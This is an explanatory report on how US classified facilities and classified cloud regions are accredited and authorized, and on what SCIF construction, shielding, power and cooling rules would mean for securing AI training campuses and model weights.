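# Classified Cloud Regions and Intelligence Agency Data Centers as Precedents for Secure AI Computing

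## What a classified computing facility is and what accreditation certifies

A classified computing facility is a room, building or group of buildings in which a government permits computers to hold and process secret information. In the United States, some of these sites belong to the agencies that use them, such as the Utah Data Center of the National Security Agency (NSA). Others belong to commercial cloud providers, which rent computing to the agencies from data centers cut off from the internet. In both cases, government officials approve the place and the machines separately, under different rules, before any secret data goes in. Public announcements often conflate the two approvals. The difference matters in judging whether a commercial site that trains AI models could win the same approvals, and what they would be worth.

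### Classification levels and the rooms that go with them

US officials classify information by the harm its release could do. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, information is Secret if its release could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material that agencies divide into compartments. It is not a level above Top Secret, but a person with a Top Secret clearance still needs approval for the particular compartment. Special access programs restrict other sensitive work, much of it military, in a similar way. Officials call classified information outside SCI and these programs "collateral".

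The type of room required depends on the material it holds. The Society of American Military Engineers' *Overview of ICD/ICS 705* gives a rough scale: a general Secret space for Secret material, a collateral area for both Secret and Top Secret material, and a specially built facility for compartmented material. According to Fisher (2026) in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, the most common type is the Defense Department's open storage area, which holds collateral information. Open storage means permission to leave classified material outside locked safes, which computing requires because staff cannot lock a running server in a safe at night.

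A sensitive compartmented information (SCI) facility, or SCIF, is a room, building or data hall that an intelligence agency has accredited to hold SCI. The governing rule is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the directive, agencies may process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an already accredited SCIF. The accompanying building specification, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), aims to protect against signals leaking from equipment, people seeing or learning things they should not, and undetected entry.

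In the process that the Society of American Military Engineers describes, a government specialist decides for each project which measures against leaked signals it requires, if any. An outsider who knows that a facility is a SCIF can therefore conclude that an official accepted its protection, but not how much shielding is in its walls. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, overstates the protection by likening a finished SCIF to a Faraday cage that no eavesdropper can defeat.

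### Regions, zones and air gaps

Cloud providers group their data centers into regions, each covering one geographic area. A region is divided into availability zones, each with one or more data centers that have their own power and network connections, so that a failure in one zone leaves the others running. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes its Top Secret cloud as several availability zones spread over more than one region. Customers who need high availability run their applications in several zones at once, and AWS suggests a second region for those who want more protection against failure.

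A classified cloud region is a set of data centers that the provider reserves for one classification level and isolates from its public cloud. ICD 705 accreditation applies to a particular facility, so a region that holds SCI in several buildings presumably needs several accreditations rather than one for the whole region.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the public internet or other less trusted networks. Users on approved networks can still connect to an air-gapped system. AWS, for example, advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud and, on the same page, offers dedicated lines into it from "suitable" customer networks. The gap blocks an attacker on the internet, but it does much less against an insider or someone who has already broken into a connected classified network. Data and software also have to come in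 from outside, and every route for them is a controlled exception to the isolation.

### Approving the building and approving the system

Accreditation is the formal decision that a physical facility meets the standard and may hold classified material. Under ICD 705, the head of an intelligence agency makes this decision or delegates it to an accrediting official. If a site falls short of the standard, the agency head or a second official may grant a waiver for a documented mission need, but the accrediting official who requested the waiver may not grant it. ODNI also requires agencies to let one another use any SCIF accredited without a waiver. The uniform standard was meant to make information sharing easier, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010).

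System authorization is the decision that a computer system inside the facility may process classified data. ICD 503 governs this decision for intelligence agencies. Its current version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, dates from October 2024 and defines authorizations as management decisions that "explicitly accept a defined level of risk" in running a system at a particular level of security in a specific environment. An authorizing official, who must be a government employee, appoints a security assessor to examine the system's management, operations and technical controls. The assessor may not take part in approving the result. The official then authorizes the system, authorizes it with conditions, or refuses, and gives reasons in writing. A system that runs at both Secret and Top Secret needs approval at each level.

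Authorization is a judgment that a known risk is worth taking. According to ODNI, when one agency accepts a risk, every agency on a connected network effectively accepts it too. This is one reason the directive also calls for continuous monitoring after approval.

Staff may install and configure classified servers only after the building receives ICD 705 accreditation, or an interim version of it, according to the Society of American Military Engineers. Each system then needs its own approval. The officials who grant the two approvals may be different people, though both are called the "AO". The building's accreditation does not certify that its servers are properly configured, but without it even a carefully secured system cannot lawfully hold SCI.

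Defense clouds have a third kind of approval. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, sorts cloud services into Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 6, the highest, covers information up to Secret, and DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) leaves anything above Secret to other policies. An independent assessor tests the service against the strictest baseline of FedRAMP, the federal cloud security program, plus further controls for national security systems. DISA then grants a provisional authorization, but an official at each military customer must still accept the risk of putting that customer's data there.

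DISA grants this authorization to a specific cloud service, not to the provider as a company. It explicitly excludes physical facilities such as data centers, which are approved separately. On military premises, the servers must be in a secure room approved for open storage under a Defense Department manual. For a provider's own premises, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors' handling of classified information, authorizes the facility clearances. Neither process uses ICD 705, so a Secret cloud region need not be a SCIF. It must have dedicated hardware, separate from the provider's other infrastructure, and only US citizens may have access to the systems.

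| | Building accreditation | System authorization | Provisional authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | ICD 705 | ICD 503 | DISA's cloud guide, Impact Level 6 |
| Object of the approval | One physical facility | One information system, at one level and in one environment | One cloud service |
| Who decides | Agency head or accrediting official | Authorizing official | DISA's authorizing official |
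| Data | SCI | SCI, and other data on systems that intelligence agencies run | Up to Secret |
| Next step | Installation of classified systems | Operation under continuous monitoring | Each customer's own authorization |

Cloud providers mostly advertise the approval of the system. AWS writes that its Top Secret cloud is "accredited to operate workloads" at that level and complies with ICD 503 and with Revision 4 of Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both are standards for information systems. The NIST catalog includes physical controls, such as limits on who may enter, but it does not replace a SCIF specification. Any building that holds SCI must be accredited, but AWS does not mention ICD 705 there, so the advertisement gives no evidence about the buildings.

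The wording is even looser for Secret regions. AWS describes its Secret cloud as "designed and accredited" to meet Impact Level 6 and ICD 503, using the term for building approvals to describe two system approvals. Announcing a second Secret region, AWS (2025) wrote that its data centers and network were "accredited" for compliance with ICD requirements and that its services were "authorized" under ICD 503 and Impact Level 6. The "accredited" claim may refer to ICD 705, but the announcement does not name the directive.

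Some of this is inherited vocabulary. ICD 503 originally had "Certification, and Accreditation" in its title, until a 2015 amendment, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems Security Risk Management*, replaced those terms with "assessment" and "authorization". The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) still refers to cloud providers "accredited to host" national security systems. Because both sets of terms remain in use, the safest practice is to ignore the verb and look for the directive's number.

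Amazon's 2026 announcement of a Secret cloud for defense contractors describes separate approvals for the service and the contractors that use it. The service has a provisional authorization from DISA at Impact Level 6. A contractor must still get DCSA's approval before using it, and then connect from its own secure facility.

The rules for both facilities and systems are changing. Fisher describes a January 2025 memorandum that required all US SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, a costly demand on contractors with older rooms. But Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the compliance plans tied to that deadline. The firm adds that version 1.5.1 of the specification remains in force, but that a revision is coming and existing accreditations will not exempt their holders from it. In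 June 2026, the White House ordered a review of cloud security policy for national security systems and a report on cloud capacity for civilian agencies at the Secret, Top Secret collateral and SCI levels.

### Why AI developers look to these sites

An AI training campus is a site of one or more large buildings whose accelerator chips work together to train AI models. Training produces a set of learned numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND warned in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief would gain a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model, and that adequate security would take far more investment than developers were on course to make. Governments built classified facilities to keep out foreign intelligence services, which are the most capable of the potential thieves. Ordinary data center standards offer less protection. The Foundation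 for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that they rarely recommend enough control of leaked signals outside classified settings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) aims to stop top-priority operations by the strongest state attackers, and it bases its physical requirements on the SCIF rules. ICD 705 itself does not apply to a commercial campus, because it covers SCI and a company's weights are ordinarily its own commercial property. Federal policy has so far relied on cooperation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026), but the partnerships it set up are for "willing" companies (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate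 Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). The memorandum also called for a roadmap that includes high-security AI computing facilities (CADE, *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*).

### What the public can know about a classified site

The standards are the best-documented part of the subject. ODNI, DISA and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center publish theirs. A standard lists what an approved site should have, but readers can't tell from it whether a particular site complies, because officials can grant waivers and they report those within the government.

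Budget papers show what an agency asked Congress for, but not what it finally spent. For a building that the agency will own, they may also describe the construction. Contract records give the value of an award, which is often the maximum that can be spent over many years and may cover several vendors. When a commercial provider builds the data center and the agency pays for computing as it uses it, there may be no public construction budget, so outsiders tend to know more about the size of agency-owned sites than about the size of commercial regions.

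Company statements reliably give launch dates and the approvals that a provider wants customers to notice. They are sales material, and usually omit the facts needed for a comparison with an AI campus. AWS, for example, gives no location, power capacity or floor area for its Top Secret cloud. Press reports sometimes supply such figures from planning files, utility agreements or unnamed officials. These figures may describe a plan that later changed, or the capacity of a whole site when only part of it is classified.

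Some of the lack of public information is due to rules. The SCIF specification warns that information about threats may become classified once linked to a facility's location, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center also restricts who may see alarm installation plans. Under ICD 705, the center's director keeps an inventory of all SCIFs, but there is no public equivalent. The closest thing to a public count is Fisher's remark that the private sector has over ten thousand secure areas. He gives no source for the number, which includes offices, conference rooms and laboratories, and he doesn't indicate how many of these areas hold a data center.

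## How a building is accredited, from first plan to final signature

Government officials first approve the need for a SCIF, then the security of the building work and the design, and they sign the accreditation only when the facility is complete. ODNI sets the rules in ICD 705 and two supporting standards. *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), or ICS 705-1, covers design and construction. *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), or ICS 705-2, covers the accreditation decision and the sharing of a finished SCIF. Version 1.5.1 of the technical specification adds the details of walls, locks and alarms.

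The most detailed public account of the steps is the Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012). It covers most of the department's SCIFs and many of its contractors', which an office of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) accredits. The NSA and two other intelligence agencies within the department follow the same ODNI rules but have their own authority over SCI, so the paperwork for their data centers may differ.

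### A sponsor and a need

Under ICS 705-1, all planning for a SCIF begins with sponsorship by an accrediting official, so a company cannot build one first and then apply for approval. In the Defense Department, the commander of the organization that needs SCI requests "concept approval". In the request, the commander lists the levels and types of SCI and certifies that the organization can staff and fund the facility for as long as it exists. A senior security or intelligence official then confirms that there is a clear operational requirement and that no existing SCIF can meet it. DIA assigns the project an identification number, and the accreditation process formally begins.

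This creates a problem for companies that are new to classified work. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) explains that a company can't win the work without a SCIF and can't justify a SCIF without the work. Under the Department of Defense manual, a contractor's accreditation also ends once the contract is over and the time allowed for closing it out has passed. A data hall that meets the full specification but has no government customer is therefore not a SCIF.

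### The plan that comes before the contract

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises project teams to take their security plans to the accrediting official before they design the building, order materials or award contracts. Following this advice is optional, but the official must approve a construction security plan before anyone awards the construction contract. The official must also approve the design concept and the final design before construction of the SCIF starts. Security officials review defense projects even earlier, before the department buys or leases the site.

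The construction security plan describes how the project will protect the site, workers, materials and drawings. The site security manager writes it and is responsible for security from planning to completion. On defense projects this person must be approved for SCI and may not work for the construction firm. The plan includes an assessment of threats from spies, technical surveillance and terrorism. It may run to a few pages for a simple alteration and several hundred for a new building. The manager sends it to DIA when the design is 30 percent complete, and DIA replies with guidance while changes are still cheap.

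The plan also governs how drawings are handled. Anyone who posts or sends a drawing that identifies a SCIF over an unprotected network must encrypt it. The Department of Defense tells staff to write "controlled space" or something similar instead of "SCIF" in bid requests, permit applications and subcontractors' plans. An outsider who searches a county's planning files for "SCIF" will therefore probably find little, even if the county has one.

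Two reviews then shape the design. The government's specialist in leaked signals decides early what shielding the building needs, because shielding costs far more to add after construction. The accrediting official uses the fixed facility checklist, a standard form describing the site's physical, technical and procedural security. The site security manager submits a mostly complete version around the end of the design phase, updates it during construction and completes it before construction ends. DIA advises against starting construction until it has reviewed the first version.

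Prefabricated buildings go through the same review, wherever they are made. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, manufacturers' claims that their containers or modular structures meet SCIF standards, and can be accredited without modification, "may not be accurate". A developer that orders modular data halls before finding an accrediting official may have to alter them.

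### What the design has to contain

A SCIF's perimeter consists of its walls, floor and ceiling, and every door, window, pipe and duct that passes through them. The walls must run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, through the spaces below any raised floor and above any false ceiling. This matters in a data hall, where cables and cold air often travel in those spaces. Builders must also finish the walls so that a break-in leaves visible marks.

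The walls use ordinary building materials. The specification's standard wall, Wall A, has three layers of gypsum board, each five-eighths of an inch thick, on metal or wooden studs with sound-absorbing fill. Wall B adds steel mesh, fixed to the studs every six inches, and Wall C adds plywood at least half an inch thick. These are suggested designs, and an existing brick, concrete or cinderblock wall can be used instead if it is equally strong. A data hall with a concrete shell may therefore already have much of the perimeter it needs.

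A vault, the heavier option, has walls, a floor and a ceiling of reinforced concrete at least eight inches thick, or of welded quarter-inch steel plate where the structure can't carry the concrete. Its door must be of a government-approved type. No storage category inside the United States requires a vault. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), a set of criteria for designers and builders, lists a vault as the minimum only for open storage in the most threatened locations abroad.

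Each SCIF may have only one primary door, with an approved deadbolt, a combination lock and an access control device. The accrediting official can allow secondary doors for entry and exit where building codes and safety require them. Emergency exits cannot be opened from outside, are alarmed at all hours and sound a local warning when someone opens them. Roll-up doors, which a data hall might use for equipment deliveries, must be steel, alarmed and bolted from the inside on both sides. Ducts could also let someone in, so a duct opening larger than 96 square inches generally needs steel bars or a grille, unless it is less than six inches across in one direction.

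Badge readers control entry while people are working inside, but under ICS 705-1 they are not enough to secure an empty SCIF. Staff must also lock the door and arm the intrusion detection system when they leave. The system must detect both attempted and actual entry by a person, and it must be installed to a standard from Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing organization. A contractor must keep a current certificate for the system.

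Soundproofing matters less in server halls than in rooms where people talk. The Department of Defense says the acoustic standard protects conversations from accidental overhearing, not from deliberate interception. An official can accredit a hall as a non-discussion area, which exempts its doors from the acoustic requirement.

### One server hall under open storage

The required strength of the perimeter depends on how the site stores sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Under closed storage, staff put all SCI in government-approved safes when they aren't using it. A hall of running servers needs open storage. Another category, continuous operation, requires enough cleared staff on duty at all times to watch every door, not counting guards, so a data hall that runs mostly unattended would not qualify.

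For open storage inside the United States, the requirements turn on security in depth: outer layers that make it likelier that someone will detect an intruder before he reaches the SCIF. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, any one of these is enough, if the accrediting official accepts it:

- a military base, government compound or contractor compound with a dedicated response force of US persons;
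- a building with its own controls on entrances, elevators and stairwells;
- alarmed and controlled offices next to or around the SCIF;
- a fenced compound with controlled gates.

The official may also devise other measures. Outside the United States, security in depth is mandatory.

A hall of servers that process SCI around the clock, usually with nobody inside, could be on a fenced campus with controlled gates, where the accrediting official accepts the fence and gates as security in depth. The same hall could also occupy part of a building on a public street, with no fence and an open lobby.

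| | Fenced campus, with security in depth | Street building, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested wall | Wall A: gypsum board | Wall B or C: added steel mesh or plywood |
| Guards' response to an alarm | Within 15 minutes | Within 5 minutes |
| Intrusion detection and access control | Required | Required |
| Primary doors | One | One |

The response time limits how far away the guards can be. A patrol car averaging 30 miles an hour covers two and a half miles in five minutes and seven and a half in fifteen, if none of that time goes to taking the call. The street building therefore practically needs guards on site or around the corner, while the campus could rely on a guard post several miles away.

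The two versions also protect the hall differently. For SCIFs abroad, the specification matches Walls B and C to a requirement for five minutes of protection against forced entry, so the wall in the street building should hold for about as long as the guards take to arrive. Wall A has no such rating, and guards on the campus may take three times as long. An intruder who reached that hall unnoticed could plausibly cut through the gypsum board, pull out some drives and leave before anyone came. The lighter wall makes sense only if the outer layers raise an alarm early, but a fence with a controlled gate can count as security in depth even though it detects very little without sensors or patrols. The accrediting official can refuse to accept the fence or ask for more, so how soon a break-in would be noticed may vary greatly between campuses with "security in depth".

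Almost any large data center campus could meet the minimum, since fences, gates and controlled lobbies are common at such sites. A commercial developer could therefore use the cheaper wall and the slower response. It also follows that the minimum was not designed around a well-equipped team that gets past the fence quietly.

### Building under supervision

ICS 705-1 requires that SCIFs be designed and built by US companies using "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and some refugees. The later technical specification gives preference to citizens but still permits other US persons. An accrediting official who allows other foreign nationals to work on the project must take measures to reduce the risk and record them in the construction security plan. Only US citizens may install and test the alarm system. The Department of Defense also requires a trustworthiness check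 for installers of alarms that protect classified information.

The electricians and plasterers on a domestic project ordinarily have no security clearance, and the project relies on watching the site. The Department of Defense manual calls for local records checks on workers, and a felony record bars a person from the site. Workers carry picture badges issued for the project and are searched as they enter and leave, preferably through a single entrance. The site security manager has access at all hours and makes unannounced visits, but need not be present all day. The rules are much stricter abroad. Specially trained technicians with Top Secret clearances watch uncleared workers, and cleared Americans do the finishing work that closes up the walls.

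Gypsum board hides the studs, insulation, shielding and ducts behind it, so project staff may photograph them before it goes on. The Department of Defense recommends photographing the parts that construction will cover. A team that did not involve an accrediting official until late may have no such record and could have to open finished walls to show what is inside.

Supervision continues if the site grows. When builders must enter an operating SCIF, they need clearances or cleared escorts. A solid barrier between the construction area and the SCIF can remove the need for escorts. Designing these barriers into the first hall would make sense on a campus that adds halls one at a time.

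### Inspection, signature and interim approval

When construction ends, the site security manager assembles the accreditation package. For a defense SCIF, the package includes the final checklist, the alarm system's specifications, certificates and test results, and a plan for catastrophic failure. ICS 705-2 adds operating procedures, emergency plans and the review of leaked signals. The accrediting official can also order a search for hidden listening devices.

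An inspection must precede the first accreditation, but the accrediting official may designate someone else to do it. According to the Department of Defense, the inspector is typically the site security manager or their designee. DIA sends its own inspectors only in some cases. In many cases, accreditation may therefore rest on documents and inspections supplied by the organization that wanted the facility, without a visit from an independent government inspector.

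The resulting letter of accreditation identifies the SCIF, gives its storage type and effective date, notes whether people may discuss SCI there and lists any waivers. Since a March 2022 revision of ICS 705-2, the letter also gives an expiry date where one applies, according to *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, a summary by the SCIF builder Adamo Security. Until the letter arrives, nobody may bring SCI into a defense facility or discuss it there.

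Interim accreditation is a partial exception, though the public rules contain little about it. It lets staff install classified systems before the final signature, which can save time at a large data hall, where installation is slow. But in the contents list of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's 2020 technical specification, sections on interim accreditation appear only in the two chapters on SCIFs outside the United States. The Department of Defense describes a temporary accreditation for a narrower case, in which DIA takes over an existing SCIF from another authority. The owner then has 90 days to update the documents, after which DIA issues a permanent accreditation. A developer of a new domestic site could ask for interim approval, but it would be risky to build a schedule around getting it.

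System authorization under ICD 503 comes last, so an unfinished wall can delay the computers even if the system's own security documents are ready.

### Keeping the accreditation

ODNI describes accreditation as the start of a monitoring cycle. Security officials re-evaluate each SCIF periodically, taking into account the sensitivity of its programs, the threat, any alterations and its past record. Neither ICD 705 nor the 2010 version of ICS 705-2 sets the interval.

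Changes that require a new accreditation for a defense SCIF include any expansion or reduction of its perimeter and a switch from closed to open storage. The accrediting official applies the standards in force at the time of reaccreditation, so a site that expands can lose the benefit of older, easier rules. Major alterations, such as a new alarm system or changes to exterior doors and ductwork, need DIA's approval in advance. Interior changes usually need only a notification, and moving a compartment from one room to another inside the SCIF does not trigger reaccreditation. A data center operator that expects to grow has a reason to draw a larger perimeter at first, although it must then protect and staff the extra space.

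DIA can suspend or revoke an accreditation if conditions become unsatisfactory. An owner that needs to stop SCI work temporarily, for example during major construction, can remove all the SCI and put the facility in "caretaker status". The owner then has up to a year to get the facility reaccredited, unless DIA grants an extension.

### Mitigations, waivers and shared use

Few buildings match the suggested designs exactly. The first remedy for a difference is a mitigation, which is another method that gives at least the same protection. For instance, a thick masonry wall might replace gypsum board and mesh. The accrediting official approves the mitigation and records why it is equivalent. Some tested equipment, such as the approved combination locks, cannot be substituted this way.

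If no mitigation is adequate, the accrediting official must request a waiver and explain which standard the site can't meet, what alternatives the team considered, what risk remains and when the site will comply. In the Defense Department, waivers normally last up to a year, and officials review permanent ones annually.

A sponsor also needs a waiver to exceed the standard on security grounds, and the request must document a risk that justifies the extra protection. Without this rule, each agency could add its own requirements at will, which would make SCIFs hard to share. The Department of Defense says that a wall that is thicker for structural or insulation reasons should not need a waiver. But a sponsor that wanted more than SCIF-level protection for an AI data hall, because it feared theft by the most capable states, would have to justify it in a waiver request.

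Agencies must accept one another's SCIFs, a duty known as reciprocity, but only for what the letter of accreditation covers. An agency that needs open storage can't insist on using a SCIF accredited for closed storage, and a waiver for an unmet standard ends other agencies' duty to accept the facility. Reciprocity for the building also doesn't authorize a second agency's computers inside it.

A host and a tenant agency that share a SCIF for more than a few days sign a co-use agreement. The tenant accepts the existing accreditation and pays for any changes it needs, unless they agree otherwise. The host's officials usually keep responsibility for security. Inside the shared perimeter, compartmented areas can separate programs whose staff are not approved for one another's secrets. Where such an area stores compartmented material, everyone with unrestricted access must be approved for every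 compartment kept there. Several agencies could therefore share one accredited data hall, but a technician who serviced all the racks might need an escort or approval for all of their compartments.

### How long accreditation takes

Holland & Knight lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) told landlords in *Leasing SCIF Space* that "accreditation itself typically takes 12 to 18 months" and might take longer as demand rose. They cite no data and do not define when the period starts or ends. Other estimates are higher. The trade magazine Area Development gives 24 to 36 months as the "new estimated timeframe" in *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, and Plante Moran writes that the path from building to accreditation can take several years.

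These figures probably measure different things. Plante Moran includes construction, while the Holland & Knight lawyers' word "itself" suggests that they do not. In practice, construction and accreditation overlap, because officials review the plan during design and the checklist during construction. The longer estimates may also be out of date. Area Development and the Holland & Knight lawyers wrote with the stricter requirements reported in 2025 in mind, and Cushman & Wakefield reported that officials have since withdrawn the compliance plans tied to those requirements.

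Official sources confirm that accreditation is slow but don't say how long it usually takes. ICD 705 and the 2010 versions of its two standards set deadlines for reporting waivers and updating the SCIF inventory, but not for the accrediting official's decision. In September 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a network of mobile SCIFs and described access to secure facilities as "a persistent barrier" for companies. According to DefenseScoop, officials wrote that fixed classified facilities can require "significant time and investment", but they gave no average time. The department plans about 50 of the mobile units, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and a company that uses one must still hold its own facility clearance to perform classified contracts. Such units may help a small firm that needs a room for meetings and workstations, but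 they don't shorten the accreditation of a large data hall.

Survey evidence is consistent with this but does not measure the wait. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* cites a survey of more than 800 companies, published in January 2024, in which 44 percent ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. That ranking could reflect the cost of a SCIF or the lack of a sponsor as much as a queue at the accrediting office.

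A bill in Congress gives a better idea of where the time goes. H.R. 6326, introduced on November 28, 2025, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB6326* (2025), would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to produce a plan for faster accreditation of commercial SCIFs. As summarized in Congress Docket's *H.R. 6326*, the plan would have to cover:

- handling the security plan, construction and installation of computers in parallel;
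- using standard building templates to shorten the review of plans;
- letting trained military personnel review drawings at the 30, 60 and 90 percent stages;
- tracking submissions on one digital platform.

The proposals suggest that projects lose time both in the final review and between steps, while one office waits for another. They are evidence of a bottleneck, but they do not include the number of pending applications.

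Accrediting the computers may add to the wait. AWS writes that the security frameworks for classified systems, including ICD 503, often cause delays of 18 to 24 months. AWS sells services meant to shorten these delays, so it has an interest in a high number. Adding this to the lawyers' figure gives a total of 30 to 42 months, or less if a team prepares its system documents during construction.

On this evidence, 12 to 18 months is reasonable for a sponsored project, but only as a planning assumption. The time probably depends heavily on when the accrediting official becomes involved. A team with an approved plan before the first contract can do much of the accreditation work during construction. If the team waits until the building is finished, the hall may sit empty for those months, and the team may have to reopen walls.

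## Shielding, power and cooling in an accredited data hall

Computers emit faint signals that can reveal the data they process, so a SCIF may need shielding before it can open. Shielding is harder to build around a data hall than around an office because a data hall needs far more power and cooling, and every cable, pipe or duct that supplies them makes a hole in the shield.

### How equipment leaks signals

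Data moves through a computer as rapidly changing electric currents. The wires and circuit boards carrying these currents act as small antennas and give off weak radio waves. The signals can also spread to nearby metal, such as a power cable or a water pipe, and follow it out of the building. An eavesdropper with a sensitive receiver could record them and try to reconstruct the data. The US government calls the study and control of such leaks TEMPEST. According to Adamo Security, modern equipment leaks less than Cold War equipment did, but receivers can now pick up far more.

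A certified TEMPEST technical authority (CTTA), a government specialist, judges whether a SCIF needs protection against these leaks. The CTTA reviews the building plans and sends written recommendations to the accrediting official. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center tells CTTAs to consult a classified NSA list of technical threats, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce their reasoning. The center also considers it critical to identify who else occupies the building and those next to it, and a nearby diplomatic mission from a high-threat country may call for extra protection.

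A SCIF must have radio-frequency (RF) protection, at the CTTA's direction, if it processes data electronically and its signals are still too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space". The inspectable space is the area around the equipment where eavesdropping is impractical, or where the authorities have the legal power to find and remove a listening device. It can extend well beyond the SCIF's walls.

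CTTAs are scarce. Kathy Andrews of Northrop Grumman, who leads a contractors' working group on physical security, questioned whether the government could staff these posts, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Report* (2024). In May 2025 she asked the same committee to let companies test their own shielding. The office's *Transcript of the 74th Meeting* (2025) records a CIA official's reply that the agency does not test shielding because it lacks the resources, but still accredits spaces built to its standards, so an accredited SCIF may have shielding that nobody has measured.

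### Decibels and distance

Engineers measure attenuation, the weakening of a signal, in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB divides the signal's power by ten. If a server leaks one milliwatt, a shield with 40 dB of attenuation lets through one ten-thousandth of that, or 0.1 microwatts, while a shield with 100 dB lets through one ten-billionth.

Distance also weakens a signal. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance, so moving a receiver ten times farther away has the same effect as 20 dB of shielding. A signal is 40 dB weaker 1,000 feet from a server than 10 feet away. Reductions in decibels add, so a 20 dB wall combined with a tenfold increase in distance also weakens the signal by 40 dB. A hall in the middle of a large fenced site can therefore use less metal shielding than a hall on a public street for the same protection.

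Distance protects only against the interception of signals that spread through the air. A power line or pipe can carry a signal much farther with less loss. Distance also doesn't protect against a receiver hidden inside the fence, so the owner also has to control and search the land.

### Foil barriers and full shields

SCIF projects use two very different kinds of RF protection, and project documents often confuse them. Joel Kellogg of ETS-Lindgren, a shielding manufacturer, explained the difference in *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in the trade magazine In Compliance.

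The ICD 705 specification includes a foil barrier. Builders put a layer of foil inside the perimeter wall and fold it six to eight inches onto the floor and ceiling. The specification sets no attenuation figure for the barrier. The screws that hold the next layer of wallboard pierce the foil, and each hole reduces the shielding.

The second is a full shield built to NSA 94-106, a standard that is not public. Kellogg writes that it requires metal on all six sides, with special doors and a filter or other treatment at every opening. The required attenuation reaches 100 dB at 10 gigahertz (GHz). Fisher's comparison of SCIFs in general to a Faraday cage fits only this kind. Kellogg's company has an interest in selling full shields, but his description of the foil barrier matches the published specification.

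### What has to cross the boundary

The size of the crossings depends mainly on how much power the equipment uses, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. The table compares a 25,000-square-foot office that uses 10 watts per square foot with an accelerator hall of the same size that uses 1,000. These are round numbers for illustration. The cooling figures assume that the water or air warms by 10°C, and that water flows at 2 meters per second and air at 10.

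| | Office | Accelerator hall |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 250 kilowatts | 25 megawatts |
| Current at 480 volts | 300 amps | 30,000 amps |
| Water needed to remove the heat | 6 liters per second | 600 liters per second |
| Width of each water pipe (one in, one out) | 2.4 inches | 2 feet |
| Duct area each way, if air removed the heat instead | 22 square feet | 2,200 square feet |

Backup equipment adds to these figures. To keep the hall running when a power feed or cooling loop fails, an operator needs spares, and each spare requires another opening in the shielding.

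A full shield needs a filter on every incoming power line, including those for lighting. The filter passes the 60-hertz supply and blocks the higher frequencies that could carry data. It also has to carry the full current, which is the main difficulty in an accelerator hall. Supplying power at 13,800 volts would cut the current from 30,000 amps to about 1,050, but the transformers would then have to be inside the shield, where they would take up space and need to be accessible to technicians.

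**Air ducts.** Air can pass through a full shield in a "waveguide beyond cutoff", a metal tube too narrow for the radio waves to travel along. At 10 GHz the tube must be less than about 0.6 inches wide. It weakens the signal by roughly 30 dB for each tube width of length, so 100 dB takes a length of three or four widths. Builders fill a large duct with a honeycomb of these tubes. The steel bars that keep intruders out of ducts are much too far apart to block the radio waves.

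Liquid cooling needs much smaller openings in the shield than air cooling does for the same load, because water carries far more heat than the same volume of air, but the openings are still much larger than an office's. A two-foot pipe is far too wide to block radio waves by itself, and filling it with water lowers the frequency at which it begins to carry them by a factor of about nine. Water also absorbs the highest frequencies, so engineers have to calculate the right treatment. One solution is to split the flow among many narrow tubes where it crosses the shield, though the pumps then have to work harder. The metal of the pipe can also carry signals. *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements*, a builder's guide from Davis Construction, recommends a "dielectric break", a section of material that does not conduct electricity, where pipes, ducts and conduits enter a SCIF.

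Glass does not conduct electricity, so a fiber-optic cable needs only a small waveguide to pass through the shielding, provided that any metal armor stops at the wall. This suits AI training, which moves large amounts of data between halls. Someone could still tap the cable outside the shielding, so classified data also needs encryption or a specially guarded cable route.

**Building controls.** Pumps, leak detectors and temperature sensors send signals to a building management system. In a fully shielded hall, each copper control line that crosses the shield needs a filter. Designers can instead use fiber at the boundary, which removes the path for leaked currents. But if the control network also connects to the outside, hackers could still use it to get in, regardless of the shielding.

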